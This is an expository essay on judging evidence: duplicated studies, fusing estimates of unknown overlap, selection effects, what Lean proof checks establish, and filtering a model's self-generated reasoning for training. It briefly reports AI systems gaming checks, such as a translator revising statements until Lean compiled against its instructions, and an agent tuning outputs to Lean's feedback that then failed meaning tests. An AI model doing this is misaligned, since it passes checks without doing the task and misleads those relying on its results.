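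Three of the repeated papers linked low vitamin D to depression. A more thorough analysis of the same survey found that the link disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and access to food. A reader who went by the number of papers or citations would still favor the link, by three to one or 30 to 2. Comparing the papers' wording doesn't reliably expose the repetition. When Maupin and colleagues had language models rewrite published papers, a leading plagiarism detector matched no more than 5% of the new text to any single source.

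### When the original data are missing

A report can substitute for missing data, as the web page did for the well's missing test result. So a later model that has none of the four nitrate measurements should move from the prior to 0.80 when it reads their average, if it trusts the report completely.

The later model can count the prior twice if the report gives the earlier model's posterior, "0.80, with variance 0.20", instead of the average. If the later model has the same prior and treats this figure as a measurement, its mean will be 4/6, or 0.67, and its variance 0.17. To avoid this, it must either adopt 0.80 as its own answer or first remove the prior from the figure, which it can do only if the report states the prior.

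Guessing at missing results can also make an analysis appear to have more evidence than it does. Senn discusses a meta-analysis of depression and heart disease in which six studies had reported only that they found no significant link. The reviewers entered each of them with a relative risk of exactly 1.0, meaning no difference, and estimated the margins of error from the number of patients. They gave one of the six, with 795 women, a range of 0.6 to 1.7. A study of 5,007 women that had published its figures had a wider range, 0.5 to 2.0, so the guessed result carried more weight than the reported result from the larger study. Senn would have left the six studies out.

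That is safer than inventing numbers, although "no significant link" contains some information, and a Bayesian could allow for the range of results that would have led to that phrase. Senn compares a report that gives neither its data nor its method to hearsay in court, which may be true but whose source can't be questioned. The later model then has to judge the claim by the author's general reliability, as it does with a restated belief.

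### Combining estimates when nobody knows the overlap

When data are missing, the model may also be unable to tell whether they overlap with the data it has. Robots often face this problem. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) mentions reusing an earlier map as a starting point. A robot that does this becomes overconfident if it treats the map as independent of its other estimates.

Forsling and colleagues simulated a car and a truck tracking a van as all three approached a junction. The car and truck regularly exchanged their estimates of the van's position. After a few exchanges, each was receiving estimates that included information it had sent earlier. When the car combined the estimates as if they were independent, it tracked the van well at first. Its calculated uncertainty then shrank so much that it gave new measurements too little weight, and its estimate overshot when the van turned.

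Covariance intersection avoids this. For two estimates it chooses a weight ω between 0 and 1 and calculates

1/V = ω/V₁ + (1 − ω)/V₂

The weights add up to 1, so information in both estimates counts only once. The stated variance is never smaller than the true average squared error, however strongly the two errors are related. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method gives a tighter bound for two estimates when their relation is completely unknown. With three or more estimates, a tighter bound may exist.

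Covariance intersection loses precision when the estimates it combines are independent. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) considers two estimates of a single number, both with variance 1. If they are independent, the combined estimate should have a variance of 0.5. If one is a copy of the other, the variance should stay at 1. Covariance intersection gives 1 in both cases, because for a single number it keeps the more precise of the two estimates. *State Estimation* (2026) calls such results pessimistic, because the method cannot use information that really is independent.

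The model in the earlier example has processed one nitrate measurement of 2.0 and reads that four measurements average 1.0. Suppose it doesn't know whether its own measurement is one of the four. Covariance intersection keeps the report's average, which has a variance of 0.25, and drops the single measurement. Combining that average with the prior, which is independent of the measurement errors, gives an estimate of 0.80 with a variance of 0.20. This is exactly right if the measurement was among the four. If it was a fifth, the correct estimate was 1.00 with a variance of 0.17, and the cautious method left out a measurement the model could have used.

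The method can still help when two estimates are precise about different things. Suppose two reports locate the source of the nitrate on a map. The first has a variance of 1 east to west and 4 north to south, and the second has the reverse.

| What the reader knows about the two reports | Variance in each direction after combining |
|---|---|
| Their errors are independent | 0.80 |
| They may share data, but their errors are otherwise independent | 1.18 |
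| Nothing about how their errors are related | 1.60 |

The last row uses covariance intersection, which lowers each report's variance of 4 in its weaker direction but raises the variance in its stronger one. The total falls from 5 to 3.2. The middle row uses a variant, inverse covariance intersection, which subtracts an upper limit on what the two reports could have in common. Knowing why the reports are dependent recovers about a third of the lost precision here, even without knowing how much data they share. Another variant, split covariance intersection, allows for dependence only in the part of each estimate that might depend on the other.

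All these guarantees require each report's stated variance to be large enough to begin with. They also concern averages and squared errors, whereas much of what a model reads is claims such as "the pipe is leaking". Forsling and colleagues note that researchers still lack a proper definition of a cautious combination for more general probability distributions.

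## How much weight a derivation deserves, before and after checking

A reader who reworks every step of a derivation doesn't need to know how reliable its author was. But a long proof may have thousands of steps. A later model that encounters such a proof in its training data may follow most of the steps, find no mistake, and still be unsure whether the proof contains one. It then has to treat the derivation's existence as evidence, much as a reader of Lucas's book treated his verdict on 2^67 − 1.

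Suppose a model searches for derivations of 1,000 true claims and 1,000 false ones. It produces a convincing derivation (one in which the reader finds no mistake) for 600 of the true claims and 100 of the false ones. A convincing derivation then has a Bayes factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6, which raises a claim's probability from 0.50 to 6/7, or about 0.86. If the claim is mathematical, the target posterior was already 0 or 1, and only the Predictor's probability changes.

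A search that produces nothing is also evidence. This happens for 400 of the true claims and 900 of the false ones, so the claim's probability should fall from 0.50 to 0.31. A dataset that keeps only successful searches omits this evidence.

The reader can also ask the same model to derive the opposite claim. If the model finds a derivation of the claim and none of its opposite, the Bayes factor is (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.4) = 13.5, provided errors in the two searches are independent, and the claim's probability rises to 0.93. Convincing derivations of both cancel out, returning the probability to 0.50.

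A derivation is checked when a procedure other than the one that produced it verifies the steps. This could be a rerun of the code or a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of a mathematical proof. Suppose a checker passes every valid derivation and 1% of faulty ones. A false claim has no valid derivation from true premises, so all 100 derivations of false claims are faulty, and one passes. If the 600 derivations of true claims are valid, they all pass. The odds that a claim is true if its derivation passes are then 600 to 1, a probability of about 0.998.

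Derivations of true claims can also be faulty, as Lucas's may have been. If half of the 600 were faulty, 303 would pass instead of 600, and the figure would be 0.997.

### A hundred attempts

These figures assume one attempt per claim. Suppose instead that the model may try 100 times and keeps only a derivation that passes. If the claim is true, it is almost certain to succeed at least once. If the claim is false, each attempt has a 10% chance of giving a convincing but faulty derivation, and the checker passes 1% of those, so one attempt in 1,000 gets through. The chance that at least one of 100 does so is

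1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095

The Bayes factor falls from 600 to 1/0.095, or about 10.5, and the claim ends at 0.91.

| Attempts allowed per claim | True claims with a passing derivation (of 1,000) | False claims with a passing derivation (of 1,000) | Probability that a claim with one is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 95 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 632 | 0.61 |

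The reader may see exactly the same text in all four cases.

A reader who also sees the failed attempts can judge the claim much more accurately. With these numbers, a true claim would pass about 60 times in 100 attempts, so a claim that passed only once is almost certainly false. That conclusion is weaker if the claim might be a hard theorem. If each attempt to prove it would succeed only 1 time in 100 even if it were true, one pass in 100 attempts raises the probability that it is true from 0.50 to about 0.80.

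The table also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the checker's mistakes depended on the claim, so that it passed any convincing derivation for 1% of false claims and none for the rest, only 10 of the false claims would get through in 100 attempts, and the figure would be 0.99. Dependence can also let through more false claims than independent attempts would, because a model that reads the checker's error messages can adjust its attempts towards whatever the checker accepts. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that translated mathematical statements into Lean. Access to Lean's feedback greatly increased the number of translations that Lean accepted as well formed, but nearly half of the increase failed a test of meaning, which required two language models from different families to agree that the translation matched the original.

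Repeated attempts don't make a result less reliable when the checker makes no mistakes. Cole's first search for a divisor of 2^67 − 1 failed, but that is no reason to doubt the factors he found later, because a wrong pair would not multiply to that number no matter how long he had searched.

### Copies, rereadings and second opinions

Ten copies of one derivation count as one piece of evidence, because a step that is wrong in one copy is wrong in all of them. Multiplying the odds by 6 for each copy would give about 60 million to 1, which only ten independent derivations could justify. An extra copy helps only to restore a line that somebody garbled in another.

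Rereading is a little better than copying, but a model that rereads its own work tends to miss the same mistakes again, because the training and habits that led it to accept a faulty step the first time usually lead it to the same judgment. Of the 700 derivations, 600 are of true claims and 100 are of false ones, so a claim is 86% probable before review. If every reviewer approves all 600 derivations of true claims, an independent reviewer who catches 90 of the 100 faulty ones raises the probability of an approved claim to 98%. If the model itself catches only 10, the probability rises to just 87%. If it is unable to recognize the other 90 mistakes, further rereading won't raise the probability any more.

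Einstein wrote "independently checked" beside his wrong figure of 1,821 seconds. A second calculation that used the same wrong mass for the Sun would have reproduced the error.

Reviewers can also overlook a mistake until they have a new reason to look for it. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a test of formal translations of problems with a single right answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the translation cannot match the problem. When the study's two judges learned that this had happened and had to explain why, they changed 17 verdicts to "unfaithful".

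An independent second checker can catch many of the false claims that pass the first after repeated attempts. After 100 attempts, 95 of the 1,000 false claims have a derivation that passed the first checker. If the second checker also passes 1% of faulty derivations, but its mistakes are independent of the first's, it will pass about one of the 95, and a claim that passes both checkers is 99.9% likely to be true. Running the first checker again would not help if it always gives the same verdict on the same text.

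### Hume's regress

If every check is fallible, so is a check on the check, and it may seem that the doubts must add up without end. The philosopher David Hume argued this in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), in a section on scepticism about reason (1.4.1).

Hume begins with mathematics. Its rules are certain, but people make mistakes when they apply them, so even a proof gives its reader only a probability, which depends on how often such reasoning has been right. Hume observes that an algebraist grows more confident in a proof each time he goes over it, more confident still when his friends approve it, and most confident when scholars in general accept it. Merchants set out their accounts in a way that exposes errors, so that they don't have to rely on an accountant's skill alone.

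A person's estimate of their own reliability is also a judgment made with the same fallible mind, so it needs correcting too, as does each further correction, which creates a regress. Hume claims that each new doubt weakens the original belief, and that nothing finite can survive an endless series of reductions. If someone starts out 90% confident in a proof and multiplies their confidence by 0.9 for each further doubt, it falls below 10% after 21 doubts.

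Hume did not conclude that people should give up their beliefs, since he thought nobody could. He argued that the mind cannot keep up such strained reflections, so the later doubts have little force. He took this as a sign that belief depends more on custom and feeling than on reasoning.

The main reply is that doubt about an estimate need not lower it. Suppose a mathematician thinks 90% of her proofs are right, but admits the true figure is equally likely to be 85% or 95%. The average is 90%, so she should be 90% confident in her next proof. Uncertainty about her reliability would lower that figure only if she had reason to think her estimate was too high. Even an endless series of reductions need not end at zero. The product 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 × …, in which each doubt is a tenth as large as the one before, never falls below 0.89.

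Part of Hume's argument survives. A very high probability has much more room to fall than to rise, so a doubt about the method matters most there. Take the claim at 0.998, and suppose there is a 2% chance that the check was worthless for this derivation and that the claim should then go back to 0.50. The overall probability becomes

0.98 × 0.998 + 0.02 × 0.50 ≈ 0.988

Most of the remaining doubt comes from the 2%, so a more accurate checker would hardly reduce it. This correction is a single step, and another would need its own specific reason for doubt. Even repeating the correction indefinitely would only move the probability toward 0.50, its value before anyone produced a derivation, and not to the zero that Hume predicted.

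### Arguments that somebody chose to show

Valid arguments can mislead when they are selected to support one side. Suppose an earlier model found ten considerations about whether a pipe is leaking, each of which either doubles or halves the odds of a leak. Four favoured a leak and six opposed it, but the model had been told to argue for a leak and wrote down only the four. A reader who starts at even odds and counts only those four will reach 16 to 1, or 94%. A reader who knows that the model left out six opposing considerations will also halve the odds six times and end at 1 to 4, or 20%.

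The standard Bayesian remedy is to condition on the fact that somebody showed X, and not merely on X. The best-known example is the Monty Hall problem. A game show contestant picks door 1 of three doors, which hide one car and two goats. The host knows where the car is and always opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat. In this case he opens door 3. If the contestant conditions only on "there is a goat behind door 3", doors 1 and 2 seem equally likely to hide the car. But the host was certain to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2, and only 50% likely to do so if it was behind door 1. Conditioning on what he did therefore makes door 2 twice as likely as door 1 to hide the car.

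In Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, the obstacle to applying this remedy generally is the amount of computation it needs. Demski considers a listener who hears a series of statements from a speaker, and argues that the listener cannot meet four conditions at once:

- The listener gives some probability to every way of listing statements that a program could follow.
- The listener believes the speaker is honest, so X is certain given that the speaker claims X.
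- The probabilities of a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- A program can calculate the listener's probabilities.

His proof sketch uses a speaker who lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The listener starts by giving some probability to the hypothesis that the speaker is doing this, and enough successful predictions can raise that probability above 50%. The listener then expects every theorem to appear eventually, and trusts the list, so it must already give every theorem a probability above 50%. The third condition then keeps the negation of every theorem below 50%. A program that calculated these probabilities could therefore separate the theorems from the statements that the axioms refute, but logicians have proved that no program can do this for all statements.

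The difficulty can arise even with a fairly simple speaker, because the listener may easily predict the next remark but be unable to work out what the whole series will eventually contain. Demski argues that the problem remains even if nobody is perfectly honest, since a listener who merely considers perfect honesty possible meets it when asking what would follow if the speaker were honest. He has no strong argument against a listener who refuses to consider perfect honesty at all, though he finds that position unappealing.

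A logical inductor instead receives X without any account of where it came from, and learns over time how to respond, because a trader could otherwise profit from its mistakes. According to Demski, it would eventually give the right answer in the Monty Hall problem even when it conditions on "there is a goat behind door 3". But this guarantee applies only in the long run, and only if the inductor later finds out what was behind the doors. Demski also grants that the usual Bayesian method remains compelling in practice, and that he has no convincing everyday example of it failing.

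His result rules out a perfect method for all speakers, but a reader can still make a rough correction for a known speaker. Someone who knows that a model tried 100 times, or wrote only in favour of a leak, can do the calculations above. A trained model may lack even that knowledge about a claim it has learned, because its weights may retain the claim without any trace of the text it came from. Demski imagines a similar case, in which an impression is so faint that an agent registers X without registering that it observed X, and so cannot allow for how X reached it.

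How much selection matters depends on the kind of argument. A valid proof from true premises establishes its conclusion even if the advocate presenting it is hiding other documents. The four considerations about the pipe only make a leak more likely, so how strongly they support that conclusion depends on what the advocate left out.

### What a Lean check establishes

A Lean file contains a formal statement and a proof of it. Lean's kernel, a small program, verifies that every step of the proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the kernel accepts the proof and works correctly, the formal statement is a theorem. The kernel cannot check whether that statement expresses what somebody meant.

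Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A Lean version about the "natural numbers" looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but its kernel would reject any attempted proof.

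A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous, because a proof of it will pass the check. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum (for instance, that a temperature curve over one day has a highest point). The theorem says that there is one point at which the function is at least as large as at every other. If "there is" and "for every" are swapped, the statement says that for every point there is some point at which the function is at least as large. This is true of any function, since the second point can be the same as the first. If such a statement enters a library under the theorem's name, later proofs may cite it as if it were the theorem.

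Checking the statement can be a large job. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means. Xena Project reports no known claim that anyone has checked all the important ones, and calls the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense if most mistakes in the definitions would make the theorem false, as in the Fermat example, because a false statement should have no proof.

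*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* tested how often models mistranslate problems into Lean, using 626 problems that each have a single answer. When three freely available models translated the problems, 46% of the translations passed Lean with at least one answer, and 5.4% passed with two different answers, so those had to be wrong. The same test found wrong translations for 1.8% of the problems that the more advanced GPT-5.6 Sol translated. The test misses wrong translations that allow only one answer, so the true error rates may be higher.

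People can also disagree about whether a correct formal theorem is the one that was wanted. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, which is part of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. After the Lean code was released, the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objected that the problem's official description excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it comes with further properties. The objection is about how much of the prize problem the checked theorem covers, not whether the theorem is correct.

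### A correct Lean proof beside a wrong argument

The formal proof may also differ from the written derivation it is supposed to verify. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a written proof that wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT found the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted, which established the claim even though the original argument was wrong.

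This kind of silent repair happens in practice. *LeanSide* (2026) translated students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged the formal version unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. A common cause was that a student's small mistake kept the Lean statement from compiling, and the system revised the statement until it compiled, although it was instructed to preserve the student's meaning.

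Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in a much more important proof. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and uses a different calculation. Elsewhere, both a bound and the argument for it differ. The researchers don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

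If a later model's training data contain only the written argument, labeled "checked in Lean", the model may be right to trust the conclusion and still learn a faulty factorization from the steps. The checker passes a derivation whenever the translator can find some valid proof of the claim, even if that proof differs from the written argument. Passing is therefore strong evidence for the claim but much weaker evidence for the written steps.

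### Bugs in the kernel

A Lean check also depends on the kernel, which has had bugs. A release note from Lean (2026) describes one, fixed in July 2026, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. With help from AI, Ramana Kumar had used it to publish a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers as saying they released a fix within an hour of receiving a report of the bug.

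*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that rechecks a proof with four additional kernels. Under close human supervision, the AI model Claude wrote one of these kernels and proved that, if set theory is consistent, it accepts no proof of a contradiction. A bug in the compiler that turns this kernel into machine code could still make it accept a false proof, so the developers also translated the kernel into another programming language, Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bug.

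This reasoning works best for accidental errors. One of the separately written kernels did not have the bug that Kumar used, but it had a different one, and he showed that a single proof could exploit both. Two checkers with unrelated bugs are independent when an author makes random mistakes, but less so when a search looks for a text that gets past both, which is another reason to ask how a derivation was found.

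Some results can only be checked by machine. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, in about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that no human could read them all. Lean's kernel, the program that checks the proof, also follows strict logical rules and shares neither Claude's training nor its methods, so there is no obvious reason it would repeat Claude's mistakes.

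A proof checker cannot establish whether a premise about the world is true. Lean could verify that four nitrate measurements with independent errors imply a mean of 0.80, but somebody has to examine the instruments to find out whether the errors are independent. Any uncertainty about that premise carries over to the conclusion.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They report solutions or progress on 372 problems. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Because the same error affected all three, they did not provide separate support for that construction.

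About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. According to a Xena Project post, though, about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. Its main Lean theorem is a corollary from the paper, which is impressive but is not the conjecture. For many of the other results, nobody had systematically compared the statements or rerun the code by mid-November, although the post gives no reason to expect failures.

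Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, besides the three withdrawals, OpenAI later revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still counted three withdrawals. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought that some of the proofs without Lean code would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Three withdrawals among roughly 400 manuscripts without code is less than 1%, but this is weak evidence of the final error rate because mathematicians will need a long time to read them all.

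The release was also selective, since OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published what it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Choosing among problems makes published claims less unreliable than choosing among attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model tries once to derive each of 4,000 claims, half of them true, and the company publishes whatever passes the imaginary checker with the 1% error rate. It will publish 1,200 true claims and 2 false ones, so a published claim still has a 99.8% probability of being true. With 100 attempts at each claim, it would publish 2,000 true claims and about 190 false ones, and that probability would fall to 91%.

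A preference for striking results can lower the figure in another way, because the most surprising claims start with the lowest probabilities. A claim that starts at 0.05 reaches only 0.97 after a single checked attempt, or 0.36 if the model had 100 attempts.

Infobae reports that Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Those failures would help readers estimate how often the model finds a derivation when a claim is true. To estimate how often it produces a convincing derivation of a false claim, they would also need the faulty proofs that OpenAI found and discarded before the release.

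## What happened when language models were trained on their own reasoning

Developers who train a language model on its own derivations have to decide which ones to keep. Keeping everything the model writes is the easiest policy, but it has produced the worst results.

### Model collapse and two early remedies

In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models get steadily worse when each generation learns from text the previous one produced. Researchers call this model collapse. Li and colleagues say this happens because a model's own text contains too few examples of rare patterns and because its mistakes reinforce themselves from one generation to the next.

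Suppose 1% of the reports on a district's wells mention arsenic. A model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 100 new reports, and a second model is trained only on those reports. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 mentions arsenic. If so, the second model never learns that wells can contain it, and neither does any model trained on the second model's reports.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that collapse is worst when generated text gradually replaces the original records, and that keeping those records in every round can limit it. A Predictor whose new dataset contains everything in D_n as well as some old answers is better off because the dataset still includes the real arsenic reports, however few of the generated ones mention arsenic.

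Zelikman and colleagues had already published a remedy for the mistakes in 2022. In their method, STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on questions with known answers, then trains only on the reasoning that led to the right answer. Later research has mostly studied such filters. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) cites studies in which a verified part of a synthetic dataset was much better training material than unverified text, and in some settings better than a full human-written dataset.

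The recent language-model experiments described here used small open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Today's strongest models may behave differently.

### Right answers reached by wrong steps

A check of only the final answer accepts solutions in which mistakes cancel out. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a solution that contains the line 9 × 5 = 50 but still ends with the correct answer, 45. A model trained on that solution may learn the wrong step.

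Zhang tested a stricter filter on Alibaba's model Qwen3-4B-Thinking, using the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In each of five rounds, the model wrote eight solutions per problem and then trained on those a filter kept. The strict filter required the right final answer, recomputed the arithmetic, checked for quantities that changed without explanation, and rejected impossible values such as a negative number of people.

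| Solutions kept | Number kept in round 1 | GSM8K score after round 1 | GSM8K score after round 5 | MATH-500 score after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per problem, chosen at random | 7,473 | 82.1% | 73.2% | 41.4% |
| Those with the right answer | 46,836 | 84.8% | 85.8% | 46.2% |
| Those with the model's most common answer | 47,561 | 84.0% | 85.1% | 48.0% |
| Those with the right answer and acceptable steps | 30,983 | 84.2% | 91.0% | 51.2% |

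The model initially scored 80.5% on GSM8K and 45.5% on MATH-500, a set of harder problems that it did not train on. Without a filter, its solutions to the same problem became much more alike over successive rounds.

The unfiltered run trained on only about a sixth as many solutions as the run that used the answer check, so the missing filter may not explain its whole decline. The comparison between the two checks is more convincing, because the step check led to a better model even though it was crude and kept a third fewer solutions. It allowed up to one equation in five to be wrong, and if it could not read any arithmetic in a solution, it automatically passed the arithmetic. This happened with roughly 22% of the solutions that had right answers.

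The model could write at most 1,536 tokens per training solution and 2,048 per test answer, which is short for a model of this kind. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to finish within the limit. But that would help under either check, so it doesn't obviously explain the five-point gap between them.

Both checks used the true answers, which a model working alone would not have. The majority vote performed about as well as the answer check without using them.

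### A model that filters its own solutions

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, removed the true answers altogether. They gave Qwen3 models of three sizes about 53,000 mathematics questions, 26,000 science questions and 9,000 coding questions, without solutions. The model wrote eight candidate solutions to each question and then judged them itself, following three kinds of instruction:

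- Guess the question from the solution alone, then judge whether the guess matches the real question.
- Look for errors of fact or logic.
- Decide whether the solution is correct.

The model repeated each judgment five times, and a solution entered the training data only if every verdict was favourable. The table shows the average gain over the original model on two new tests per subject, in percentage points. (For the middle model the paper's abstract gives figures twice as large, because it adds the two tests together.)

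| Model size (parameters) | Mathematics | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| 4 billion | 8.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| 8 billion | 4.6 | 2.7 | 5.0 |

Only one of the 18 individual scores fell, the smallest model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. That model had started with a higher score on this test than either of the larger ones, which suggests that score differences on it are a weak indicator of ability. The largest gain was 10 points on the 2026 AIME, a 30-problem competition, which amounts to three more problems solved per attempt.

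Training on unfiltered solutions made the 4-billion-parameter model worse on both coding tests than it was before training. But Lee and Liang cite an earlier method, Simple Self-Distillation, which improved code generation by training a model on its own unchecked output. When the model wrote only one or a few solutions per question, a stricter filter that required more favourable verdicts sometimes left too little to train on.

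Lee and Liang used tests with known answers to choose which version of each trained model to keep, so the procedure used some outside information.

### Why a filter from the same weights can help

A model can catch mistakes it has just made. It doesn't have to be reliable to be a useful filter, as long as it accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones.

Suppose 600 of a model's 1,000 solutions are right, and the model's own check accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The accepted set has 540 right and 160 wrong solutions, so the share of right ones rises from 60% to 77%. If five such checks made independent mistakes and a solution had to pass all five, 354 right and 4 wrong solutions would remain, raising the share to 99%. A check that accepted right and wrong solutions at the same rate would leave the share at 60%.

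Asking different questions is one way to make the mistakes less alike. Lee and Liang also tried a filter that asked five times whether a solution was correct. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics scores by 4.9 points, while the filter that asked three kinds of question raised them by 8.4. But the varied filter needed up to four times as many calls to the model per solution, so part of its advantage may come from extra computation.

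Researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for the advantage of checking an answer over producing one. Cole's factors are an extreme case because one multiplication confirms them. Most solutions to word problems can't be checked so quickly, but a reader of a finished solution still doesn't have to work out which approach to try.

Lee and Liang's procedure resembles the closed loops that Li and colleagues warn against, but it could still help the models use what they already had. Lee and Liang show this directly by having the original models write eight solutions to each test problem and judge them all, which takes up to 8 + 8 × 4 × 5 = 168 calls per problem.

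| 4-billion-parameter model | Calls per problem | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 59.3% | 39.3% |
| Original, writing and judging eight solutions | up to 168 | 68.0% | 45.3% |
| After training on solutions it had judged | 1 | 69.3% | 46.0% |

HMMT is another mathematics competition. The original model could already score nearly as high as the trained model, but it needed a lot of computation. Training let it reach the higher scores in a single attempt on problems that were not in the training data, so the weights must have stored something more general than the answers, such as which approaches tend to hold up when checked.

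### Training a model to check

Checking solutions can be hard for a language model. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three Qwen2.5 models to judge whether another model's solutions to mathematics problems were right. The models judged correctly between 46% and 64% of the time.

The researchers then trained two copies of each model. They rewarded one for solving problems and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right.

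| Model size (parameters) | Change in judging accuracy after training to solve | Change in judging accuracy after training to judge | Problems solved after training to solve | Problems solved after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +0.4 | +16.7 | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | −4.6 | +5.9 | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | +4.4 | +5.0 | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training models to solve problems did little to improve their judging, except in the largest model. Training them to judge, however, made them about as good at solving, on average over six tests, as training them to solve. Some individual results differed widely. On the 2025 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 18.1% of problems after training to solve and 11.7% after training to judge.

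The models trained to judge also wrote much shorter solutions, about a quarter as long for the largest model. Chen and colleagues think these models had become better at catching and correcting mistakes in time. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into half-finished solutions to 1,545 problems. The model trained to judge recovered clearly more often than the one trained to solve, which did barely better than the untrained model.

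This experiment also relied on known answers, which the researchers used to decide which verdicts to reward. It therefore doesn't show that a model can become a good judge on its own. It does suggest that a model can learn about as much from being told when its own verdicts are wrong as from being told which answers are right.

### When a check reduces error

Sheen and Zhou derive conditions under which checking helps in linear regression, a method that predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. Their model first learns d weights from n real measurements. If the measurement noise has variance 1, its typical prediction error is about √(d/n). The model then generates m synthetic answers by adding random noise of size σ to its own predictions. A verifier with access to the correct answers accepts every synthetic answer within δ of the correct one, and the model learns its weights again from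 the accepted answers.

A single question shows how this can work. Suppose the true value is 1.0 and the model predicts 0.8. With noise of size σ = 1, its 1,000 answers spread widely around 0.8. The verifier accepts those between 0.9 and 1.1, so δ = 0.1, and about 78 pass. Within such a narrow range the answers are spread almost evenly, so their average is very close to 1.0. When δ is much smaller than σ, the remaining error is approximately

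old error × δ² / (3σ²) = 0.2 × 0.01 / 3 ≈ 0.0007

plus a random error of about 0.007, because only 78 answers passed. The noise produced some answers better than the model's own prediction, and the verifier picked them out.

Sheen and Zhou measure squared error, so the contribution of the old error shrinks in proportion to (δ/σ)⁴. If δ is smaller than σ, and σ is at least as large as the model's typical error, then the error of the retrained model (not counting the noise in the thing it predicts) is of the order

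(d/n) × (δ/σ)⁴ + dδσ/m

Without a verifier, the error is of the order d/n + dσ²/m, so the old error remains in full and the noise adds to it.

The number of accepted answers, about m × δ/σ, must also be large compared with the number of weights, and the answers must vary enough. If the noise is smaller than δ, and δ is smaller than the model's typical error, the old error stays at about d/n however many answers the model writes, because the verifier mostly accepts answers to questions on which the model was already accurate.

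A stricter check (a smaller δ) can even make the result worse if developers retrain only some of the weights, as they often do with large models to save computing power. The frozen weights keep their errors, which scatter the accepted answers. Reducing δ leaves fewer accepted answers but does not reduce this scatter. When the noise is large, the part of the error due to scatter is smallest when δ is about as large as the typical error that the frozen weights cause.

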